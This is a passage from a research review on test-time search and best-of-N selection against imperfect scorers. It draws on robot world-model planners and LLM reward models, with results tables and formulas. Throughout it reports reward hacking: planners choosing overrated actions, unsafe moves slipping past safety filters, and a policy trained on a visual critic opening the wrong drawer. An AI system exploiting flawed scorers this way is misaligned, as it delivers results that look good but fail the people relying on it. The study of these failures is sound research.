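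The shape of the error distribution matters too. Hu and Tang found that the normal formula overstated how reliable the scores were when a few rewrites had extreme effects. In the glitch example, a formula that shrinks every score by the same fraction would leave the glitch in first place. A planner that accounted for the glitch would instead estimate that a candidate scoring 10 is worth −1. *Video Language Planning* uses a simple version of this idea by discarding clips that show implausibly fast progress.

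If the size of each error is unknown, a planner can use unfamiliarity as a substitute. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network does badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. Accuracy then fell much less as candidates were added. But the penalty can count against a good action just because it is unusual, and it gives little protection against the scorer's mistakes on familiar material.

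## What happens when a planner tries more candidates against a flawed scorer?

A planner that compares more candidates finds better actions but also more overrated ones. The net effect is hard to measure because the true value of the rejected actions is usually unknown. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, solved this by using an accurate simulation as the robot's world and adding errors only to the copy that scored its candidates. Over all 60 test cases, the robot did better with 75 candidates than with one, even when the scores were faulty. In some cases, it did worse with 75 than with 30 or five.

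### A robot with faulty predictions

The robot's movements come from π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction to actions. At each decision the model samples up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicts what each would do over five control steps, and a fixed rule scores the prediction:

$$\hat R = 0.5\,\hat S + 0.5\,\hat T$$

The safety score *Ŝ* is 0 if the simulator predicts no safety-rule violations, and it falls to −1 if it predicts five or more. The task score *T̂* runs from −1 to 1 and rewards progress such as grasping an object and carrying it towards its destination. The robot executes the sequence with the highest total, then replans. Khattar and colleagues call the simulator and the scoring rule together the verifier.

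The researchers compared an exact verifier with three faulty ones. The first faulty verifier added random error, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The second simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and the third simulated one that responded too strongly.

The tasks come from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a simulated robot handles objects under safety rules, such as keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. There were 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the robot attempted each case ten times per setting. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a rule.

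| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8 | 10.3 |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8 | 4.5 |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5 | 9.8 |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7 | 7.8 |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8 | 9.5 |
| All three faulty verifiers | 75 | 47.0 | 9.1 |

With the faulty verifiers, safe completion improved just over half as much as with the exact verifier, but violations fell only about a fifth as much. Even when the predictions were exact, most of the extra candidates did little to help finish tasks, because safe completion had already reached about 50 percent with five candidates.

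The predicted scores were much higher than those from the exact simulator. With noisy positions and 75 candidates, the chosen actions had an average predicted score of 0.190, but their average score in the exact simulator was 0.020.

Some groups of tasks got worse as candidates were added:

| Tasks | Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion (%) | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, level 2 | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82 → 70 | 10 → 18 |
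| Obstacle avoidance, level 0 | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34 → 14 | 4 → 16 |
| Handing over a soda can | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60 → 20 | 40 → 80 |
| Placing a frying pan | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the table can't show how common such reversals are. Each single task had ten episodes per setting, so successes on the soda can task fell from five to one. The human-safety group had 50 episodes per setting, and its successes fell from 41 to 35, which could be due to chance. With 18 attempts per case, the group's success rate still fell, from 77 to 64 percent, while the rate with the exact verifier stayed above 80 percent. The obstacle-avoidance reversal weakened.

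It is also unclear whether the human-safety group shows exploitation. If the planner were finding ever more overrated actions, their predicted scores should rise while the results got worse, but the average predicted score fell along with the results between 30 and 75 candidates. The frying-pan task fits the pattern better, since its average predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while the exact score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot placed the pan safely every time with the exact verifier, but almost never with the noisy one.

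### Unsafe actions that look safe

A planner can choose an unsafe action even when the simulator predicts the violation, because progress on the task outweighs the penalty. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice, and a heavier penalty would prevent it. In a missed unsafe choice, the simulator predicts no violation, but the action causes one.

An obvious safeguard is to discard every candidate with a predicted violation and pick the remaining one with the highest task score. This was tested on saved decisions from the 40 cases at levels 0 and 1, using the verifier with noisy positions. The safeguard chose an unsafe action 95 times when given the first five candidates at each decision, and 161 times when given all 75.

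The safeguard fails because an unsafe action whose violation is missed gets a safety score of 0, the same as a safe action. All candidates with no predicted violation tie on safety, so if the combined score picks one of them, it picks the one with the highest task score. The safeguard picks the same candidate, so it doesn't change the planner's choice.

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and an apple, and the fastest route knocks the bottle over. If the noise moves the bottle out of the way in one prediction in ten, a single candidate on that route has a 10 percent chance of passing the filter. With fifteen such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 79 percent, and the planner is likely to choose a candidate that passes because it reaches the apple soonest.

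Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can remove these choices. This is true of any rule that only checks whether the simulator predicts a violation, but a stricter rule could catch some of the errors caused by noisy positions by requiring the predicted path to stay 20 centimetres clear of every obstacle. It would also reject many safe actions, and it wouldn't help when the predicted path is wrong by more than that margin.

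The increase from 95 to 161 may partly reflect the counting method, which excluded 268 decisions in which the safeguard rejected all five candidates. With 50 or more candidates, at least one always passed. Some of the additional unsafe choices may therefore come from situations in which a smaller set would have left the robot with no accepted action. Missed choices also increased with the other two faulty verifiers, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

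### Scorers learned from preferences

Real scorers' errors come from training. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained small neural networks on pairs of short recordings. In each pair, the better recording was labeled. A planner then searched for actions that the networks scored highly. In the main experiments, the planner used an exact simulator, so the scorer was the only learned part of its predictions.

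The planner starts from the actions of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It adds random noise to make 256 candidate plans of 20 steps each, scores them, and executes the first action of their weighted average. The weight of plan *i* depends on its predicted score *Ĵᵢ*:

$$w_i \propto \exp(\hat J_i/\lambda)$$

When the temperature λ is high, all the plans have nearly equal weight. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the plan with the highest score, as in best-of-N. Harder search here means giving more weight to the top-scoring plans while keeping the number of candidates the same. The table gives the true return, which is the total reward the robot actually earned in an episode, for gentle search (λ = 3) and hard search (λ = 0.01).

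| Task and training pairs | Imitation policy, no planning | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 898 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
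| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic | 1,111 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

The last column shows that hard search usually helps when the scores are right. Hopping is the exception, because the robot often falls over and a 20-step plan is too short to account for falls. With learned scorers, harder search lowered the return in every row except the drawer with 2,000 pairs. Quadrupling the training data made search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. In another task, opening a window, search helped with every amount of data, so the number of labels that makes a scorer safe to search against depends on the task.

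The most accurate labels led to the worst result. Bakshi and Bose labeled pairs of drawer recordings themselves, without seeing the true returns, and matched the true ranking in 97.6 percent of the pairs they could decide. A scorer trained on 300 of these pairs was right on 97 percent of the pairs held back for testing. When the planner searched hard with this scorer, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

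They traced much of the problem to 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When they trained a scorer on all 300 pairs in the correct order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they kept the correct order but left out the 55 close pairs, hard search never opened it. The planner's candidates are noisy copies of one plan, so the scorer has to judge small differences like those in the close pairs.

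A scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs of camera images failed in a similar way. It ranked 87 percent of the test pairs correctly, about the same as a scorer that received the robot's exact state. Hard search with the image scorer opened the drawer in only one run out of ten, and the return fell from 791 to 283. Accuracy on test pairs is a poor predictor of this failure because those pairs resemble the training recordings, while the planner compares actions it generates itself. Across the planner's candidates, scores from the state scorer trained on 500 pairs had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

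Bakshi and Bose also replaced the exact simulator with five small networks trained on recorded transitions. With a perfect scorer, hard search still gave returns of 688 on running and 1,013 on the drawer, well above the imitation policy. With a learned scorer, harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on running and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. In these two tasks, the flawed scorer reduced returns more than the flawed simulator did. This result may not hold for video generators, which have to predict far more than these networks did.

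They also tested ordinary best-of-N, with noisy copies of the imitation policy's action as candidates. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Choosing the best of 16 with a scorer trained on 500 pairs earned 530 and 375. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, choosing beat the single noisy action at every number of candidates. But even a perfect scorer only recovered what the imitation policy earned without noise, so search could add little in this test.

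### Sampling from the high scores

One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-N draws a candidate at random, giving higher scores a higher probability. For predicted scores *x*₁ to *x*_N, it executes candidate *i* with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j)}$$

With β = 0, the agent is equally likely to pick any candidate, and a very large β gives best-of-N. In the hard-disk example, the predicted scores and true values were 0.3 and 0.2 for "Office Products", 0.8 and 0.7 for "Electronics", 0.5 and 0.6 for typing "Disk", and 0.9 and 0.1 for the misleading "Clearance" link. With best-of-N, the agent clicks "Clearance" and gets 0.1. With β = 5, it clicks "Clearance" 56 percent of the time and "Electronics" 34 percent, and the average true value of its choices is 0.34. On a page without the "Clearance" link, using β = 5 instead of best-of-N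 lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.65. Using β = 5 therefore improves the overall average only if such a link appears on more than about one page in six.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show how to choose β. If *v* is the true value, the effect of raising β slightly is

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[v] = \mathrm{Cov}(v, x)$$

where the covariance is over the candidates the rule currently tends to pick. A sharper choice helps as long as higher scores still go with higher true values among them. The algorithm HedgeTune looks for the β at which this stops being so. In a test where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers, a tuned β gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N from around 50 candidates onwards. But tuning requires the true values of a sample of candidates, which a web agent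 could only get by executing them. Yu and colleagues also argue that the method improves little on best-of-N, which they say already stays close to a model's usual answers unless the number of candidates is enormous.

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-N on their robot with 75 candidates and four values of β. When the simulated arm was too weak, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2. When it was too strong, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 percent and reduced violations from 9.5 to 7.2. With noisy positions, the largest gain in safe completion was only 1.3 points.

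These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of four settings on the same episodes is itself a small case of best-of-N. Two of the safe-completion rates are higher than the 49.8 percent that best-of-N achieved with the exact verifier. The difference could be due to chance, but soft selection may also be compensating for something besides the injected errors, such as the score covering only five steps ahead.

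### Changing the weights

If one part of a score is less reliable than another, a planner can give it less weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add up several scores *s*₁ to *s*ₘ with weights ω₁ to ωₘ, and fit the weights on a set of *k* decisions with known true rewards *g*:

$$x_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} \omega_\ell\, s_{\ell ij}, \qquad J(\omega) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\, g_{ij} - \lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

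Here *j* runs over the candidates at decision *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the soft best-of-N probability with β = 1. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase *J*, the average true reward of the selected candidates. The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit. The full method also includes a language model's own probability for each answer as one of the scores, and corrects for the fact that the candidates came from that model.

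The method works best if the scores make different mistakes. In a simplified case that Wang and colleagues analyse, if each scorer alone picks the better of two answers 84 percent of the time, four independent scorers together would be right 98 percent of the time. If the scorers' evidence has a correlation of 0.5, the four would be right 90 percent of the time, and adding more scorers could never raise that above 92 percent. In the robot experiment, the safety and task scores come from the same faulty simulation, so their errors may well be related.

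Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for each faulty verifier. The table compares the result with soft best-of-N using the original weights. For noisy positions, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 cases. For the other two verifiers, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the remaining 57.

| Verifier | Fitted weights (safety, task) | Safe completion (%) | Violations (%) |
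|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 0, 8.4 | 45.5 → 47.7 | 8.5 → 9.2 |
| Arm too weak | 6.8, 5.4 | 54.2 → 48.8 | 3.2 → 5.1 |
| Arm too strong | 5.8, 12.1 | 52.3 → 53.9 | 5.4 → 4.4 |

On the human-safety tasks where results had worsened with 75 candidates, the new weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Overall, they improved results with the same verifier only slightly, and they made results worse when the arm was too weak. With noisy positions, the best fit gave the safety score no weight, presumably because the predicted violations were so unreliable, and actual violations increased.

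The new weights also changed how sharply the rule favours high scores. When the arm was too weak, the original rule multiplied the task score by about 326 before taking the exponential, and the new one multiplied it by about 86. The worse results could come from this weaker preference for high scores as much as from the new balance between safety and progress.

### Penalising uncertain scores

Pessimistic best-of-N lowers the scores of candidates that the scorer is likely to misjudge. In the version by Yu and colleagues, which penalises unfamiliar answers, the planner picks the candidate with the highest

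$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

where *r̂* is the predicted score, *T* the scorer's features for answer *y*, and *P* the attempt of a small network, trained on typical answers, to reproduce them. Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answer mathematics and reasoning questions, with up to 512 candidates each. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, and the second is the accuracy with 512.

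| Questions | Score only (%) | Score minus penalty (%) | Penalty only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supplied the typical answers. On the other two sets, the planner did best when it ignored the score and chose the most typical-looking answer. The penalty still helped there, but it couldn't make up for a scorer that was mostly wrong. Part of its benefit may come from favouring the required answer format. In one example, the scorer ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked this format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

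The proof that the penalty helps assumes a simple model in which the scorer errs only on unfamiliar features unrelated to the true reward. This model leaves out failures that look familiar, such as a robot narrowly missing a cup.

Bakshi and Bose tested another form of pessimism in their planner. They trained five scorers and rated each plan by the mean of their scores minus the standard deviation. Under hard search, this raised the return on the drawer from 504 to 801 with 500 synthetic pairs. It had little effect with human labels (216 to 261), and on the plate the return fell from 436 to 406. The five scorers had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes, so their disagreement understated the real spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

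They also derived a limit on how hard a planner should search. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of plan *i* relative to equal weighting, and σ the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the N candidates. If the chosen weights have a predicted gain of Δ̂ over the average candidate, the true gain Δ satisfies

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat\Delta - \sigma s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

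With equal weights, *s* is 0. If all the weight goes to the best of 256 plans, *s* is about 16. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top plan scores about 2.8 above the average, so a gain is certain only if σ is below about 0.18. This threshold assumes the worst case, in which the largest error falls on the chosen plan. The typical loss is much smaller.

Bakshi and Bose use this limit in a rule that estimates σ by having someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, then restricts the search to what the estimate allows. With rankings based on true returns, the robot completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run, but its return was still only 86 to 94 percent of what the imitation policy achieved without planning. When the person who had labelled the training pairs also did the ranking, the robot opened the drawer in five of ten runs, because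 the check couldn't detect mistakes that the person and the scorer shared.

Changing the training data worked better. Replacing half of the 500 synthetic drawer pairs with recordings of the planner's own behaviour raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. Adding the pessimistic average of five scorers raised it to 975, above the imitation policy's 898.

### How injected errors differ from those of generative simulators

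Because Khattar and colleagues created the errors themselves, they could hold the robot and its tasks constant and look up the exact score of every chosen action. Their experiment shows that faulty predictions alone can cancel much of the benefit of extra candidates. It can't show how many candidates a planner can safely try with a learned simulator, because they chose the size of the noise, and another size would probably have given different results. Their errors also aren't biased toward success, since the physics engine leaves a cup on the table if the simulated arm misses it.

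Generative simulators can be biased towards success, even when the instruction describes a failure. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot simulators, the instruction said that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the video model Wan2.2 generated a successful lift with no visible flaw. *MiraBench* attributes such errors to training data in which most attempts succeed.

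In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well Cosmos Policy, the world action model from Nvidia's Cosmos family, distinguishes successful action sequences from failed ones. They altered successful sequences, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and executed them to see which still worked. On one set of tasks, the model gave 79 percent of the failed sequences a value above 0.5, where high values indicate success. It ranked a successful sequence above a failed one about half the time, which is chance level. Trying more candidates would do little to help a planner that had to tell such sequences apart using these values.

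A model can give failures lower scores without getting better at ranking successes above them. On a set of longer tasks, the model gave values above 0.5 to only 2.5 percent of failures, but also to almost no successes, and its ranking was no better. After Xu and colleagues trained the model further on altered sequences with verified outcomes, the share of failures with high values on the first set of tasks fell to 30 percent, and the model ranked successes above failures 74 percent of the time.

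A learned scorer's errors can also be concentrated on outcomes that look like success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a visual model called Robometer as the reward. This is training rather than best-of-N, but both favour outcomes with high scores. Robometer ranked successes above failures 85 percent of the time overall, because most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise. It ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54 percent of the time. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, the latter change being within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer succeeded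 in 17.5 percent of trials, up from 10.8 percent before training, and opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent, up from 8.3.

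## How much can robots gain by choosing among imagined futures?

A better scorer can help a robot only if some of its candidates are really better than others. To measure how much perfect choice would gain, researchers save the state of a simulated robot, execute one candidate and let the robot finish the task. They then restore the saved state and repeat the process with the next candidate. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with the world action model Cosmos Policy and estimated that choosing perfectly among 16 candidates would raise its success rate from 68.9 to 79.2 percent. The three scorers they tried on the same candidates achieved none of this gain. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran each candidate several times and found that much of the apparent gain from perfect choice is luck.

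### Separating good candidates from lucky ones

A candidate in these experiments is a short stretch of movement, usually 16 steps, in a task that may last 500. The model samples its later actions at random, so the same candidate can lead to success in one run and failure in the next. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and each succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the runs are independent, at least one candidate will succeed about 81 percent of the time. An experimenter who ran each candidate once and kept the best result would report a gain of more than 70 percentage points, although choosing among equally good candidates can't improve the success rate.

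In an invented example, a robot tries each of four grasps four times. Repeating the runs makes it possible to tell whether a grasp succeeded because it is good or by luck.

| Grasp | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | failure | 75 |
| B | failure | failure | success | success | 50 |
| C | failure | failure | failure | failure | 0 |
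| D | success | failure | failure | failure | 25 |

A random choice succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. Every run contains at least one success, so keeping the best result of each run gives a 100 percent success rate. Grasp A has the highest average success rate, 75 percent.

The held-out estimate chooses a grasp using three of the runs and scores it on the fourth. With run 4 held out, it chooses A, which succeeded in the other three runs but fails in run 4. With run 3 held out, it chooses A again, and A succeeds. With run 1 or run 2 held out, A and B tie, and only A succeeds in the held-out run, so each of those runs counts as half a success. The held-out success rate is 50 percent, and the gain over a random choice is 12.5 points instead of 62.5.

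If A had succeeded in run 4 instead of B, A would have succeeded in every run, and the held-out figure would have risen to 100 percent. Keeping the best result would still have given 100 percent, because that figure depends only on whether any grasp succeeded in each run.

The quantity that matters is the headroom, which Gao and colleagues define for *K* candidates as

$$O^\star = \max_c p_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c p_c$$

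where *p*₍c₎ is the true probability of success after candidate *c*. It equals the average regret of a random choice. The held-out estimate is too low on average, because a few runs are a poor guide to which candidate is best. The highest average is too high, because of the optimizer's curse. The true headroom should lie between them.

An agent can benefit from a lucky run only if it can keep the result. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulator that they can copy and resume. The agent tries several continuations and then carries on from the end of the best one. Carrying on from that point accounts for most of the available gain. With the stronger policy, all the candidates began with the same action at 84.9 percent of decisions, yet their returns could differ substantially. A physical robot has to execute its choice in the world, where later events may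 turn out differently.

### A gain from six decisions

Yuan and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy on four tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen: opening a door, closing a door, moving an object from the counter to the sink, and turning off a stove. At 42 of the 48 decisions, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all of them failed, so the choice made no difference. At the other six, an average of 17.7 percent of the candidates succeeded. Always choosing a successful candidate at those six would therefore raise the success rate there by 82.3 percentage points more than choosing at random, or 10.3 points across all 48 decisions.

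Four of those six decisions came from a single attempt to turn off the stove. Without that attempt, the estimated gain falls to 4.0 points.

The three scorers were the model's own value estimate, the similarity between the current and predicted images, and a language model's judgement of whether the predicted image showed progress. Their choices succeeded at 66.7, 68.8 and 66.7 percent of decisions. At the six decisions where the choice mattered, the three scorers together picked a successful candidate only once. Random choice would have succeeded about once in six attempts, so six decisions are too few to show that any scorer is worse than chance.

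A second experiment used 64 decisions from separate episodes, and the robot executed all 32 predicted actions instead of the first 16. The choice mattered at 13 decisions, spread over all four tasks. Always making the best choice would have raised success from 50.2 to 59.4 percent, while choosing by the model's value estimate raised it to 51.6 percent. Most of that small gain disappeared when the experimenters broke ties at random.

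Yuan and colleagues also tested selectors that chose among four candidates at every decision of an episode, across 24 tasks. The best of 17 selectors raised success from 65.9 to 66.8 percent, with an uncertainty range for the change from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.2. This gain is probably also an overestimate, because it comes from the best of the 17.

### Running the candidates again

Gao and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the same model on three RoboCasa tasks. With one run per candidate, keeping the best result raised success from 46.1 to 58.3 percent, much as Yuan and colleagues had found. Gao's group then ran the candidates four more times at every decision where the results had differed and at a quarter of the other decisions.

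In these runs, the apparent gain was 10.2 points and the held-out gain was 0.9 points, or about 9 percent of the apparent gain, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 27 percent. About 98 percent of the variation in results between candidates changed when the random seeds changed. Adding candidates kept raising the apparent gain, but the held-out gain stayed near zero.

The 16 candidate actions sampled from the model were nearly identical. After 16 steps, they typically left the gripper within 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres of the same place.

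The 9 percent figure probably understates how much a good selector could gain, because it is based on three trials per candidate, each scored as a success or failure. Gao and colleagues therefore ran each candidate from three models 17 times on LIBERO-Plus, a robot benchmark in which they varied the object layout or the robot's starting position.

| Model | Apparent gain (points) | Share from held-out runs (%) | Share from highest average (%) |
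|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 7.9 | 24 | 52 |
| Flex-π | 4.3 | 33 | 66 |
| Fast-WAM | 6.4 | 33 | 63 |

By these estimates, choosing perfectly would improve Cosmos Policy by 1.9 to 4.1 points at each decision, and luck accounts for a third to three-quarters of the apparent gain across the three models. The results failed stricter tests that Gao and colleagues had set in advance, including one that required the upper limit for Cosmos Policy to fall clearly below half. Luck is a large part of the apparent gain, but the evidence doesn't support treating 9 percent as a general figure.

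### Making the candidates different

To create real alternatives, Gao and colleagues took the model's own action and added a steady push in one of six directions, such as up or left. The pushes moved the gripper by about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres. Choosing among these candidates improved held-out results by 4.5 to 16 points over the model's own action, except in one test where the pushes made little difference. Between 67 and 95 percent of the apparent gain remained in the held-out test.

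Yuan and colleagues had also tried to get more varied candidates by picking the four most different actions from 32 samples. Perfect choice among these succeeded at 72.9 percent of decisions, the same rate as among the first four samples. These candidates were all the model's own samples, whereas the pushes added movements that the model would rarely generate.

Bad choices also do more harm when the candidates are more varied. The largest pushes lowered the average success rate by 7 to 14 points. The gains came almost entirely from decisions where the model's own action tended to fail. The table shows results for Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus, with its own action and six large pushes as the candidates.

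| Choice | Change from the model's own action (points) |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | −8.1 |
| Model's value estimate | −9.6 |
| Best candidate, held-out estimate | +11.2 |

A scorer that can't rank the candidates does little harm when they are nearly identical, but when they differ, planning with it can be worse than not planning.

### What the value estimate misses

Gao and colleagues trained the value estimate further on 1,200 recorded attempts. About 90 percent of the time, it then gave a higher value to a state that led to success than to one that led to failure. But its ranking of the candidates within a decision still had almost no relation to their results. Most of its training concerns large differences, such as whether the robot is already holding the cup, while the candidates at one decision differ only in what the robot does next.

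The imagined futures contained information that the value estimate did not capture. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to Cosmos Policy's internal representation of each predicted scene, using the candidates' real results as labels. They then measured how well the model ranked candidates left out of the fitting, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the RoboCasa tests, the linear model averaged 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the value estimate and 0.15 for the same kind of model fitted to the real future.

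To check whether the linear model used the action's predicted consequence or only the action itself, the researchers compared the parts of the representation that encode each. The predicted scene scored 0.23 and the action 0.15. After they removed what the action could explain, the scene still scored 0.11, so the prediction did add something to the ranking.

They report no detectable loss from using imagined futures in place of real ones, but their test allowed a difference of up to 0.15, which is large next to scores of around 0.2. For Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus, the uncertainty range was narrower and ruled out a loss of more than about 0.06. Imagined and real futures were both weak guides, partly because they covered only the next few steps and the result often depended on what happened later.

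### Stepping in when the robot is likely to fail

Gao and colleagues used these findings to build a selector from a gate and a ranker. The gate estimates how likely the model's own action is to fail. If the risk is low, the robot executes that action. Otherwise, the model predicts the results of 12 pushes, and the ranker, which was trained on real results, picks one of the pushes. The selector runs at most three times per episode, at steps 0, 32 and 64.

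An earlier version had no separate gate. Tuning it showed that the safest setting was never to change the action, because pushes do harm on average. The gate limits pushes to decisions where they risk less.

Across 1,176 new decisions, the selector raised success by 2.0 points per decision. With the same gate, a random push lowered it by 1.9 points, and the push that had worked best in training raised it by only 0.1. The table gives success rates over whole episodes.

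| Episodes | Model alone (%) | With selector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, all | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Familiar tasks, changed starting position | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Familiar tasks, changed object layout | 88.6 | 87.4 |
| Unseen tasks, changed starting position | 62.6 | 69.8 |

The selector had not trained on the "unseen" tasks, but the underlying robot model was the same. The test on these tasks changed only the starting positions, where the selector had already done best. Still, the gain was positive in 30 of the 40 tasks, and the researchers had fixed both the selector and the test in advance.

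It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from imagining the future. In a test on the training data, a ranker that was given only the current scene and the direction of each push gained 1.9 points per decision, compared with 2.5 for the full selector, a difference within the margin of error. Both were trained on the results of about 30,000 simulated runs, and that training may matter more than the predicted images, as it did for the direct judge ForeCritic.

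### The audit and its rendering fault

In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a more negative result with Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa. They set their criteria before looking at the data, then ran eight candidates twice at each of 263 decisions in four tasks. Choosing by the model's value estimate was 1.66 points worse than choosing at random. Much of that deficit came from the task of turning on the stove, but choosing by the estimate was still 0.77 points worse without it.

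The held-out gain from perfect choice was 1.40 points, with an uncertainty range across episodes from −0.25 to 3.40. Using the highest average gave 7.1 points, about five times as much. At 82 percent of decisions, all 16 runs had the same result. At 20 decisions, one candidate succeeded twice while another failed twice, but randomly shuffling the results would produce about 15 such cases. Two runs per candidate are too few to show how much of the remaining difference is real.

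Liu and colleagues describe their candidates as diverse because no two were identical. But their own measure implies that two candidates typically differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in each component of the movement. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the gripper ends up in almost the same place.

The audit also found a fault in the simulation software. After a reset, the previous simulation can stay in the computer's memory, and deleting it later can damage the current simulation's image storage. The robot then receives frozen or scrambled pictures, and the software reports no error.

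| How the robot chose its actions | Episodes with corrupted pictures |
|---|---|
| Directly, one sample per decision | 8 of 1,200 |
| Best of eight samples | 0 of 40 |
| Planning with separate predictions and value estimates | Up to 65 percent |

A comparison between a robot that plans and one that doesn't could be unfair, because the planner is much more likely to act on corrupted pictures. Fixing the fault that corrupts the pictures raised successes from 102 to 105 in a test of 200 directly controlled episodes. Liu and colleagues used only verified pictures for their selection results, so the fault doesn't explain why the value estimate did badly. Gao and colleagues independently found the same fault in 20 of 3,600 episodes and checked their own runs for it.

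### A selector that reports larger gains

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a selector called WISE improved two other world action models. For each of four candidates, WISE sums three scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the movement is smooth and within the robot's limits. Another, from the visual model Robometer, measures how much progress the last imagined picture shows.

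The remaining score compares the proposed action with the imagined video. As in UniPi, a separate model infers movements from the video, and the score falls the more these differ from the movements the robot would make. If they differ by an average of one standard deviation, the continuous part of the score falls from 1 to 0.37. The score can catch a candidate whose video shows a successful grasp that its action wouldn't attempt, but not one whose action and video agree on a grasp that would slip in reality.

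The table gives success rates on RoboLab with the model Cosmos 3 Edge, and on LIBERO with the model DreamZero.

| Selector | RoboLab, 50 episodes (%) | LIBERO, 2,000 episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, one sample | 6.0 | 75.1 |
| Future Consensus (agreement among imagined futures) | 18.0 | 75.9 |
| GeoBoN (agreement between camera views) | 20.0 | 77.3 |
| Robometer alone | 20.0 | 77.4 |
| WISE | 24.0 | 78.3 |

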